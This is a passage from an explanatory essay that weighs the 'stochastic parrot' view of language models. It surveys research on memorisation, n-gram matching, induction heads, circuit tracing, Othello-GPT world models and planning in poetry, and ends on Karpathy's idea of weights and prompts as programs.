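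The same paper describes a second test that is easier to turn into an experiment. A developer trains a model on all the Java code on GitHub, with no inputs or outputs, and then asks it to run a program. Bender and Koller think this request is plainly unfair, and they take that as a sign that the model hasn't learned what Java means, since a system that had would know how to execute it. Colleagues pointed out that GitHub also contains unit tests, short checks that pair inputs with the outputs a program should give. Bender and Koller concede that a model could learn Java's meaning from these, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. It is not obvious why that would be necessary, because when a file runs a function and then states the result, predicting the next token already amounts to predicting the output.

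They also consider translation systems trained only on separate texts in two languages. They write that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but one could instead infer that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Anyone who reasons this way can respond to each success by saying that the task never required meaning. That makes the claim about meaning very hard to refute by experiment, so most of the evidence below is about recombination.

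### From a lookup table to n-gram rules

The crudest form of recombination is retrieval. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, later nicknamed "Blockhead", that holds intelligent conversations by finding the user's words in a giant database of all possible exchanges and printing the stored reply. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) argue that a language model is not literally a Blockhead, because it can memorise only a limited amount and it writes text that does not occur in its training data.

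Counts of short runs of tokens are a more plausible candidate, because they also apply to new text. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) trained a transformer with 160 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories generated by GPT-4, and one with 1.4 billion weights on Wikipedia. He then tested how closely rules based on counts from the training text could match the models' predictions on unseen text.

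Each rule looks at up to seven of the latest tokens and does one of three things with each: it keeps the token, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard. Take the context "the tired dog". If a rule keeps all three tokens, it uses whatever followed "the tired dog" in training. If it drops "tired", it uses whatever followed "the dog". With a wildcard in the middle, it pools the evidence from "the tired dog", "the brown dog" and "the furry dog", and gives the next token $t$ the probability

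$$R(t) = \frac{\text{count}(\text{the} * \text{dog}\; t)}{\text{count}(\text{the} * \text{dog}\; *)}$$

where each asterisk stands for any one token. With seven tokens of context there are 378 distinct rules. For every position in the test text, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities came closest to the transformer's, and checked whether both had the same token in first place. They did in 79% of cases on TinyStories and 68% on Wikipedia. After "Roxy loved to", for example, the transformer's first choice was "play". So was that of the rule "full stop, any token, loved to", though the story actually went on with "climb".

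The figures look less impressive once one considers how the rules were chosen. The selection used the transformer's own answer, and different positions could have different rules. A person could "predict" football results in the same way by waiting until each match was over and then naming whichever of 378 pundits had come closest. Nguyen also reports how the match changes when there is less choice:

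| Rules available, using up to seven tokens | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed rule: the longest run of latest tokens that occurs in training | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| The best run of latest tokens, of any length | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| The same, with the option of dropping tokens | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| The same, with wildcards as well | 78.9% | 67.7% |

Only the fixed rule in the first row could have predicted the transformer's choice in advance, and on Wikipedia it was wrong more than half the time. The gap of 22 to 24 points between the first row and the last comes from adding rules and choosing among them afterwards.

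Nguyen calls his result a description of the predictions, not an explanation, because an explanation would specify beforehand which rule applies when. He also notes that with enough rules the match would be trivial, because a set with one rule for every token in the vocabulary would always contain one that agreed. To check that the match for his own rules was not trivial, he measured how much of the probability the best rule placed differently from the transformer. On TinyStories this fell from 74% with one token of context to 27% with seven. The longer rules therefore do capture some of the transformer's behavior, though even the best of them still differs considerably from it.

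Some predictions fit the counts better than others. When Nguyen trained the model five times on the same stories in different orders, the predictions that came out the same each time were usually close to one of the rules, even when the exact context was rare. During training, the model's predictions first grew closer to those based on short contexts, then drifted away from them while still approaching those based on six or seven tokens. Increasing the model's size from 160 million to 1.4 billion weights barely changed how well the rules matched its predictions on TinyStories, though the larger model predicted the stories better. All these models are tiny by current standards, and Nguyen thinks leading models clearly go well beyond such rules, citing a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics as an example.

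Nguyen's rules are short but varied, whereas infini-gram, a system that Liu, Min and others described in 2024, has a single rule. It finds the longest stretch of the current text that occurs anywhere in the training data and uses the counts of what came next. The stretch can be any length, and the work's title mentions scaling to a trillion tokens. Because the rule is fixed in advance, comparing its predictions with a language model's is a fairer test than picking the best of hundreds of rules. The rule is less useful where the text is new, since the longest match may then be only a few words long.

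### How much text models memorise

Models do store some of their training text word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They counted a passage as memorised if the model would reproduce its next 50 tokens exactly at least once in a thousand tries. This is a stricter standard than it sounds, because the probabilities of the 50 tokens multiply. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 90% would reproduce the whole passage only about 0.5% of the time:

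$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$$

Most of the models had memorised very little of most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely. About 91% of the Harry Potter book lay in passages that the model would reproduce at least once in a hundred tries. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, the figure was 0.4%. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few books almost entirely, but only about 0.6% of passages across the whole collection of nearly 200,000 books.

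Cooper and colleagues also checked that their method didn't mistake lucky guesses for memory. They tested Llama models on books published after the models' training ended. In one of these books, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, every passage had a probability at least a trillion times too low to count as memorized. Microsoft's Phi 4, which did not train on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce parts of one copyrighted book, but these were quotations from sources like the King James Bible.

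Commercial products have the same kind of memory. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from August and September 2025 that extracted 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so the figures don't rank them. Most of the tests on eleven copyrighted books yielded 10% or less. Newer models have since replaced these four, and the figures may not apply to them.

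Counting matches with the training text can also overstate how much a model has memorised, because some text is easy to guess. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model completed 1.6% of a set of Python functions almost exactly as in its training data. A reference model did the same for 1.2%. The paper counts as memorised only the functions that Olmo 3 matched and the reference model did not, which were 0.5% of the set.

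Long copied passages are therefore rare outside a few well-known works. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) tested a Portuguese model called AMALIA and found that more than 99% of its continuations matched the original document for at most six words in a row. This is good evidence that the model is not a Blockhead, but much weaker evidence that it is not a parrot, since a system that stitched together short pieces would produce matches of about this length.

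### Tasks where familiar text helps

*Embers of Autoregression* reported a subtler sign of the training text's influence, which is that models do better when a task or its answer is common. One test used a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "png". GPT-4 decoded these messages correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was improbable.

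The experimenters chose tasks on which they expected models to struggle, because the effect can only appear where a model makes mistakes. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary users run into it. The experiments also used a model from 2023.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, measured how much of this effect remained in OpenAI's o1. The model's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. How common the task was mattered less than it had for earlier models. When making acronyms, o1 scored 99.9% using the second letters of words and 100% using the usual first letters, but the second-letter version took far more tokens. When the tasks were harder, accuracy was again higher on the common versions. If every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting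 the list alphabetically than in reverse. It was also better on the cipher with a shift of 13, which is common on the internet, than with a shift of 12, unless the answer was a very probable sentence.

Researchers were still finding the effect in small models in 2026. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families strings of random letters and asked which shift had produced them. Random letters provide no evidence for any shift, so a model without preferences would give each of the 26 possible shifts a probability of about 4%. All three models clearly preferred some shifts, but their preferences differed from one another's.

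Better instructions can reduce the effect of frequency. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B did well with letter shifts of 1, 3 and 13 and worse with the rest. Its method adds a general strategy for the task to the prompt. This helped most with the less common shifts, possibly because the strategy covers what to do when the count runs past the end of the alphabet. Adding instructions does not change how often a shift occurs in the training text, so frequency alone cannot explain the improvement.

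For larger models, the clearest evidence from 2026 comes from programming. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) consists of 80 short problems to solve in obscure languages such as Brainfuck, which has only eight symbols, and Shakespeare, whose programs are written as plays. GPT-5.4 solved 9 of the 80 problems in its best language, Befunge-98, and 5 in Brainfuck. No model solved a problem above the easiest of four levels. Yet models solve nearly all the same problems in Python or JavaScript, according to *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026).

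The low scores show what models could do when writing directly in an obscure language, but don't set a limit on what the same models can do with tools. They seem to strongly support the parrot view, because the problems stay the same and only the amount of available text in the language changes. But the second paper's title suggests a way round the difficulty through metaprogramming, which means writing programs that produce or transform other programs. An agent that does this still relies on a language it has seen often, but uses it to work in one it has rarely seen.

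### Mathematics that no text contained

If a model solves a problem that nobody had solved, it can't have copied the solution. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For four points the answer is five, achieved by joining two equilateral triangles along a side. Erdős conjectured that for large numbers of points, the maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), an essay by a writer with doubts about the word "reasoning", notes that the model solved the problem "in one shot".

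Soon afterwards, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns sets of polynomial formulas that turn one list of numbers into another. Under the conjecture, other polynomials can always undo the transformation if a certain determinant built from the formulas' derivatives is the same non-zero number everywhere. The mathematician Terence Tao remarked in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

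Tao's second point matters because a system that stitches text together at random, with a checker to pick out anything true and new, can succeed only if true results are common enough among the random ones. If brute force would almost certainly have missed the counterexample, something must have directed the search towards it. Counts of what usually follows what in mathematical writing are a poor candidate, because formulas that happened to satisfy the condition would look much like the countless similar ones that did not.

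Both results probably recombine known ideas, as a defender of the parrot analogy could point out, but so does most mathematics by people. The more freely the pieces can be broken up and rearranged, the less this description rules out, since every English text recombines known words. The original claim was more specific, that models combine pieces "haphazardly", guided by probabilities. Recombination does not explain how a model chooses the right few ideas out of thousands and fits them together into a valid proof, much as Nguyen's rules did not explain which of them would apply.

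Millière and Buckner describe a more careful sceptic, who says that models interpolate, so they succeed on problems sufficiently similar to their training examples and fail unpredictably elsewhere. Bender and Koller cite supporting evidence from a 2019 experiment in which BERT, an early language model from Google, did surprisingly well on a test of arguments. When the experimenters added negated versions of the questions, BERT's score dropped to chance, because it had been relying on cue words. The poor results in Brainfuck fit the same pattern.

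It is harder to judge whether new mathematics resembles the training data. Research papers are plentiful in that data, so a sceptic can say that a new theorem lies somewhere between old ones. But the sceptic needs a measure of similarity that is fixed before the model answers. Otherwise, every success will count as similar to the training data and every failure as different. The two results also don't show that models are reliable on unfamiliar problems, because they are successes that people noticed, and they don't show how often the same models fail on comparable problems.

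Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, conclude that the parrot metaphor suited earlier models but that people should drop it for models trained to reason. Unlike parrots, these models gain information from their own output, because they write out intermediate steps, test them and build on the results. Kempt and Lavie also worry that the metaphor leads the public to underestimate what models can do, which is a good reason to use it carefully but doesn't affect whether it is accurate. The metaphor may not have suited earlier models either, since the best fixed n-gram rule missed over 40% of the choices of a very small transformer trained on children's stories.

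### What new results imply about meaning

These results do not refute Bender and Koller's argument, partly because it covers only systems trained solely to predict strings, and the systems that produced the results were also trained in other ways. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks gives a model much the same kind of information as the unit tests that Bender and Koller accepted as partial grounding. They also accepted that a system could learn some aspects of meaning from text paired with photographs. So someone can accept their whole argument and still think that a current model has learned some meaning.

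The model has probably learned meaning by the standard they set for Java. They held that a system that knows what a programming language means can do the right things with its programs, and they accepted that language can be about abstract worlds as well as physical ones. Someone who produces a correct counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture has done the right thing with polynomials, on a question whose answer could not be found in the surrounding literature. It would be odd to accept running a program as evidence of meaning but not this.

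The same evidence has little relevance to words for physical things, such as coconuts and bears. Rules that can be written down fully define polynomials, whereas the octopus failed because it had never encountered the things the words referred to. New theorems also don't settle the question of communicative intent. A proof is valid whether or not its author wanted to tell anybody anything, so if meaning is defined as requiring that wish, no amount of correct mathematics would be enough to establish it.

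*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* also claims that language models produce text without any model of the world, a claim that does not depend on this definition. Bender, Gebru and colleagues inferred it from how language models are trained, without examining the inside of one. Researchers can test it by examining what a trained network contains.

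## What has been found inside models that text counts cannot explain?

Transformers with more than one layer reliably learn a short procedure that no table of training counts could carry out. The procedure correctly continues a repeated string, even one that nobody has written before.

### Continuing a random string

Suppose a prompt contains the random words "lamp seven gravel oboe thirst" and then repeats "lamp seven". The obvious next word is "gravel". If each word is one token, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ strings of this length, so the training text almost certainly doesn't contain this one. A table of word counts could fall back on shorter runs, but it would then predict a word that usually follows "seven", such as "days".

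Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain how two attention heads in different layers find the right answer:

1. The head in the earlier layer looks one position back. At "gravel", it adds the information that the previous token was "seven".
2. The head in the later layer, called the induction head, looks for a position whose previous token matches the current one. At the second "seven", it finds the first "gravel".
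3. The induction head copies the token it has found, which raises the score of "gravel".

These steps work the same way whatever the words are. They normally need two layers, because the second head uses the first head's output. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, a later study of how these circuits form, calls the process a "match-and-copy operation".

Olsson and colleagues found that in models with at least two layers, the heads formed abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text. Before this period, the average penalty was less than 0.15 lower at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th; afterwards it was about 0.4 lower. One-layer models improved in this way only when the experimenters changed their design so that each position's key could include information from the previous position.

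Removing the heads gives stronger evidence. In small models without MLP layers, this eliminated almost all of the benefit the models got from earlier text. The experimenters did not run this test on their largest models, so the evidence for those models is mainly that the two changes happened together.

The procedure also causes characteristic mistakes. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". Once the heads had formed, models became worse at predicting this "Potter", because they predicted another "Dursley".

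Some induction heads match more than identical words. In a model with 13 billion weights, one head that copied random strings also helped to translate, by attending to the English word whose translation should come next in the French or German sentence. Another worked on lists such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. On problems like this, it put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type, often skipping lines that shared a word but had a different pattern. These are a few selected heads, and nobody had worked out their mechanism in as much detail as that of simple induction heads.

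### Counts of the prompt

Induction heads show that a model does more than look up counts from its training text, but they don't refute "just statistics", because an induction head can itself be a way of counting.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small transformers on sequences of two or three symbols. A different, randomly chosen Markov chain generated each sequence, so memorising the transition probabilities of one was no use for the next. The best strategy was to count within the sequence itself. If symbol $i$ has occurred $N_i$ times with something after it, symbol $j$ has followed it $c_{ij}$ times, and there are $k$ symbols in total, the best estimate is

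$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}$$

Suppose there are three symbols, and A has so far led to B twice and to C once. The optimal estimate is then 3/6 for B, 2/6 for C and 1/6 for another A. The transformers came close to this optimum. At first they gave every symbol the same probability, then they predicted from how common each symbol was in the sequence, and then they switched quite suddenly to counting pairs. By the end, the head in the second layer was attending to every symbol that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, in effect building Shannon's bigram table from the prompt.

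Whether a network learns to do this depends on its training data. In *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025) trained transformers of various sizes on between 1 and 10,000 chains with 30 states each. With few chains, the networks memorised the transition probabilities and failed on new chains. With many chains and a large enough network, they estimated the probabilities from the prompt, and the attention pattern of induction heads appeared. A single chain was enough if the experimenters shuffled the names of its states for every sequence, because the network could then no longer memorise which state tended to follow which.

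Every network was trained to predict the next token, but some learned stored probabilities and others learned a procedure for estimating them. The second kind is still doing statistics in the ordinary sense. The experiment therefore refutes the claim that a model is "just counts of its training text", but the claim that it is "just statistics" is too vague for the experiment to refute.

### From Dallas to Austin by way of Texas

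Induction heads match and copy what is already in the prompt. To answer "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to use information that is not in the prompt.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe how they draw the attribution graphs used to study such cases. They train a substitute for the model's MLP layers, built from as many as 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. For a small 18-layer model, the best substitute gave the same most likely next token as the original model in only 50% of test cases, though the test excluded easy cases where the original was very confident.

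To study a particular prompt, the researchers add correction terms, which nobody can interpret, to make the copy's output exactly equal to the original's. They also hold the attention weights at their values in the original, so a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. Finally, they remove the least influential features and connections from the graph. The graph still needs testing by intervention, because the copy may compute the same output in a different way.

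In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues also interfered with steps other than "Texas". When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became weaker and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features left the "Texas" features largely unchanged.

The model therefore identifies the state partly separately from working out what to say about it. A count of how often "Austin" occurs near "Dallas" has no such separation. It is also hard to explain with text counts why replacing "Texas" with "California" inside the model made it answer "Sacramento", because the experimenters did not change the prompt.

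### Choosing the rhyme first

Lindsey and colleagues gave the same model the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

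These features affected the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. The "rabbit" features helped to produce "like", which leads naturally to a comparison with an animal. Suppressing them made the model write towards "habit". The researchers also inserted features for "green" or "rabbit" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the new line ended with the inserted word. For example, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, the model originally wrote about a peaceful night, but with "green" inserted it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Inserting "rabbit" in another poem produced "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents something closer to the animal than to the spelling.

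In the couplet about the rabbit, the insertion worked only at the line break, which is where the graph showed the rhyme being chosen. This is good evidence that the model plans, in the modest sense that it represents a word it has not yet written and uses it to choose the words that lead up to it. It does not show that the model plans whole poems or is aware of planning.

In a third experiment, the model had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features that appeared to work across languages, 20 were active for all three prompts. The experimenters then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" that they had found using an English prompt. The model gave a suitable synonym in each language, although the new features had to be about six times as active as usual. The model could not work out which Chinese character to write from counts of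 English words, so the shared features must represent something more abstract than runs of tokens. English still has a privileged role, because the shared features connect more strongly to English output words.

These experiments show that such mechanisms exist, but not how common they are. The graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts, and the published examples come from those. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the copy may have lacked the relevant features. The model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, from October 2024, and the method gives no direct information about other models.

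### A board that nobody showed the network

That Dallas is in Texas is only one fact, whereas Bender and colleagues claimed that language models have no model of the world at all. Such a claim is easier to test with a world small enough for researchers to know everything about it.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of the board game Othello, all made up of random legal moves. Each game was given only as a list of squares, such as C5 or E3, without the board, the disc colours or the rules. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips them over. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of all the discs in line with it.

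On new games, the model's first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. That copy's first choice was illegal 0.02% of the time. Some of the missing board positions could still arise from other openings, but the sequences of moves in the missing games were new to it.

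The experimenters then trained probes to read the board from the network's activity. The best one was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for a similar probe on an untrained network. They also edited the activity until the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, even though the moves in the prompt led to a different one. Later layers partly undid the change, so they had to repeat the edit at each one.

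Their simplest probes, which could only add up weighted numbers, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that these probes failed because the network represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these roles swap every turn. A simple probe can read the board if it is trained to label discs "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Adding a vector to the network's internal state is then enough to flip a disc in its representation of the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the result to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and reported that the models learned very similar features of the board.

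Researchers disagree about how the network works out the board. Later work on Othello-GPT suggests that it uses many independent rules, each for a small part of the board. One such rule might be "if the last move was A4, B4 is the opponent's and C4 is mine, then B4 flips". The network may also have learned a compact general rule for flipping discs in every direction, since finding many local rules doesn't rule that out.

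This mainly concerns how the network updates the board, though some people treat it as a refutation of the world model. A person who tracked a game with hundreds of memorised rules would still know where the discs were. The local rules matter more in unfamiliar positions, where a general rule would still work but a missing local rule would cause an error.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, object that even if a board can be read from inside a network, the network may not rely on it when learning something new. They gave board positions random labels of 0 or 1 and trained networks on a few labelled games. If a network organises games by their boards, two games that lead to the same board should get the same predicted label, and games that lead to different boards should often get different ones. A transformer already trained to predict Othello moves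 scored 0.70 on the first test and 0.62 on the second, where 1 is perfect. One that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so the earlier training had not helped.

One proposal is that networks keep only "enough of" the Othello board to work out the legal moves. When Mamba, a network of a different design, was trained to draw the board, it often got the colours of discs wrong. Yet the legal moves on the wrong board were frequently the same as on the right one. This makes sense because the network's original training penalised wrong moves but not wrong boards.

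These results are consistent with those of Li and colleagues. The edited boards show that Othello-GPT uses information about discs to choose moves, and the random labels show that similar networks do not readily use that information for an unrelated task. The network can be said to have a "world model" if the term means a representation that guides predictions, but there is good reason to say it lacks one if the term means knowledge that carries over to any new question about the same world.

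### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues asked the same question about planets. Kepler could predict where a planet would be from the shape of its orbit, and Newton later explained the shape with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new orbits accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

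They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which by Newton's law is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies and $r$ is the distance between them. The force predictions were poor. When Vafa and colleagues used software to find the formula that best fitted the predictions, the results were nonsense, and differed between five samples of solar systems. For one sample, the force was supposedly proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. A comparison model that received the true masses, distances and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

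This comparison may be a little unfair to the transformer. A light planet's path around the sun hardly depends on the planet's mass, but the force on it does, so a list of positions may not contain everything needed to calculate the force. Even so, a network that had learned Newton's law should use the same law for every sample.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure partly to how the experiment turned positions into tokens. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token, which started as a random vector. The network therefore had to learn that interval 3,000 is next to interval 3,001. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

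Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary numbers instead, with some noise added in training to stop small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions a network could use, and checked how well a probe could read two kinds of quantity from its activity. The figures are the share of variation that the best probe explained:

| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
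|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

A network given two positions seems to calculate forces, as Newton would, while one given a hundred seems to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler would. The evidence comes from probes, so it doesn't prove that the networks use these quantities to make their predictions.

The networks that fitted ellipses predicted the orbits more accurately, because using a long record makes predictions less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction therefore did not favor Newton's explanation. This supports Vafa and colleagues' warning that excellent predictions do not show that a model has found the underlying law. It does not support the idea that the network stores counts, since the network has to compute the ellipse for a new orbit from that orbit's own positions.

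### Impossible events

Games and simulated planets are convenient to study, but they are far from the world that people write about. In *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025), Lepori, Hu and colleagues asked whether language models distinguish between probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events. Brown University's April 2026 account of the study, *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?*, gives the example of cooling a drink with ice, with snow, with fire and with yesterday.

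The experimenters took pairs of sentences from different categories, recorded the model's activity at each sentence's final full stop, and subtracted one recording from the other. Averaging these differences gave a direction in the activity that separates the two categories. They then tested each direction on sentences from other collections. In models with at least two billion weights, the directions separated even improbable events from impossible ones with roughly 85% accuracy.

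Simple word counts are unlikely to explain this. The sentences used to find the directions came from a collection in which all four categories are about equally frequent in ordinary text. Some test pairs also had the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher".

The directions also matched people's uncertainty. Lepori and colleagues used them to predict what share of people would call an event possible, and did the same with the probability that the model gave to each sentence. For Gemma 2, an open model from Google with 9 billion weights, the results included these:

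| "Someone is about to…" | Predicted from internal directions | Predicted from sentence probability | People who said "possible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 94% | 62% | 97% |
| clean a cloud | 9% | 57% | 5% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 67% | 63% | 53% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 25% | 60% | 5% |

Sentence probability still gives some indication of whether an event could happen. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) found that models, on average, give probable events the highest probability, followed by improbable, impossible and inconceivable ones. But a sentence's probability also depends on other things, such as how common its words are, so it is a less reliable guide.

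Lepori believes that models have encoded "something like the causal constraints of the real world". The experiment supports the weaker conclusion that models represent how plausible people would find an event. A model could learn this from descriptions of what people do with fire and drinks, without any general understanding of heat. The experimenters did influence what models wrote by changing the models' activity along these directions, but they call this evidence preliminary.

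### Is it all still interpolation?

In *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, & Co* (2025), the economist Brad DeLong replies to an enthusiastic account of the rhyme experiment. He thinks language models are too simple for words like "planning" and "reasoning", even as metaphors. He describes them as very flexible functions that take in a string of words and return the words that come next. He estimates that a string of twenty words, unless it is a quotation or cliché, has less than a 0.1% chance of having been written before. The function therefore has to interpolate, or fill the gaps between the strings in its training data. He compares this to kernel smoothing, the averaging method that resembles attention.

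DeLong is right that naming a feature in a graph does not explain why the model learned it. But in a broad sense, any function fitted to examples and then applied to new cases interpolates, including one that has learned the rules of arithmetic. The claim that models interpolate in this sense is compatible with every experiment in this section.

Three days later, DeLong (2025) made a more specific claim in *Another Brief Note on the Flexible-Function View of MAMLMs* (his abbreviation for modern machine learning models). He wrote that a model takes word sequences "close" to the prompt and averages their continuations.

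This version has trouble explaining "lamp seven gravel oboe thirst". The training text contains other repeated strings, which could count as close to the prompt because they also repeat, but each continues with its own words, so an average of their continuations would not favour "gravel". To get the right answer, the model needs something equivalent to "whatever came next last time", which it can fill in from the prompt. The Dallas experiment raises a similar difficulty. Replacing "Texas" with "California" inside the model changed the answer, even though the prompt, and therefore the training sequences close to it, stayed the same.

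A defender of interpolation could reply that closeness should be measured in the model's internal activity rather than in its words. This is plausible, but the explanation then depends on how the model turns words into that activity, which includes representing "Texas" as a separate part that other steps can use. On this account, the model both interpolates and uses intermediate steps, so the two descriptions are compatible.

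DeLong also expected interpolation to run into limits, but he did not say where, so later progress can't strictly refute him. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture is harder to reconcile with DeLong's view that a model summarises what people "typically say in analogous linguistic situations", because nobody had stated that disproof before.

Better evidence would come from cases where the two views make different predictions. A model that averages over similar examples should get steadily worse as problems become less like its training data, while one that has learned a general procedure should keep working as long as the procedure applies. In a small test of this kind, Lepage and colleagues trained networks only on Markov chains with 30 states and tested them on chains of other sizes. A network with ordinary learned vectors for the states did worse on smaller chains. A network given new random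 vectors for the states in every sequence did almost as well as direct counting, even on chains more than twice as large as those it was trained on. Both had learned to estimate probabilities from the prompt, but only the second network's method was largely independent of the number of states.

Researchers could test large models in a similar way by making the same change across many questions. If "Texas" is a general intermediate step, replacing it with "California" should also change the model's answers about the state's governor, its largest city and its neighbours. If the model relies on a separate shortcut for each question, some answers should still be about Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found hints of a mixture of the two. They could also replace Texas with places that are not American states, but they sometimes had to insert the new features more strongly, perhaps because such places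 fit less naturally into steps the model had learned for states.

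## Is a trained language model a computer program?

The steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin resemble a program that finds the state, looks up its capital and prints the answer. Whether this makes a language model a program depends on which part of the system the word "program" refers to.

The short code that runs a model is a program. Carlini wrote his C version line by line, and for that code the weights are only a data file. But one program's data can be another program. A Python script, for example, is a text file that does nothing until the Python interpreter, usually written in C, runs it. People who call the model itself a program have something similar in mind. Some claim that the weights are a program that the short code runs, and others claim that the prompt is a program that the weights run.

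### Software 2.0 and Software 3.0

Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later directed AI at Tesla, argued in a November 2017 essay, "Software 2.0", that the weights of a neural network are a program. He used "Software 1.0" for explicit instructions that a programmer writes and "Software 2.0" for things like the weights. Each setting of the weights is a different program, and training searches for a good one. According to Full Stack Deep Learning's *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* (2019), a set of notes on one of his lectures, the search is efficient because it covers only a continuous part of the space of possible programs. A small change to a weight makes a small change to the predictions, so training can improve the program bit by bit, whereas changing one character of a C program usually breaks it.

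In the abstract of another talk, *Andrej Karpathy on Building the Software 2.0 Stack*, Karpathy describes developers who spend less time designing algorithms and more time curating large, varied and clean datasets, which "indirectly influence the code".

He extended the scheme to prompts in his June 2025 keynote, *Software Is Changing (Again)*. He argued that a large language model is a new kind of computer that people program in English. A typical neural network in 2017 did only the job its developers had trained it for, whereas a language model can use the same weights to translate a letter or write a recipe, depending on the prompt. Similarly, a laptop does different jobs depending on the software it loads.

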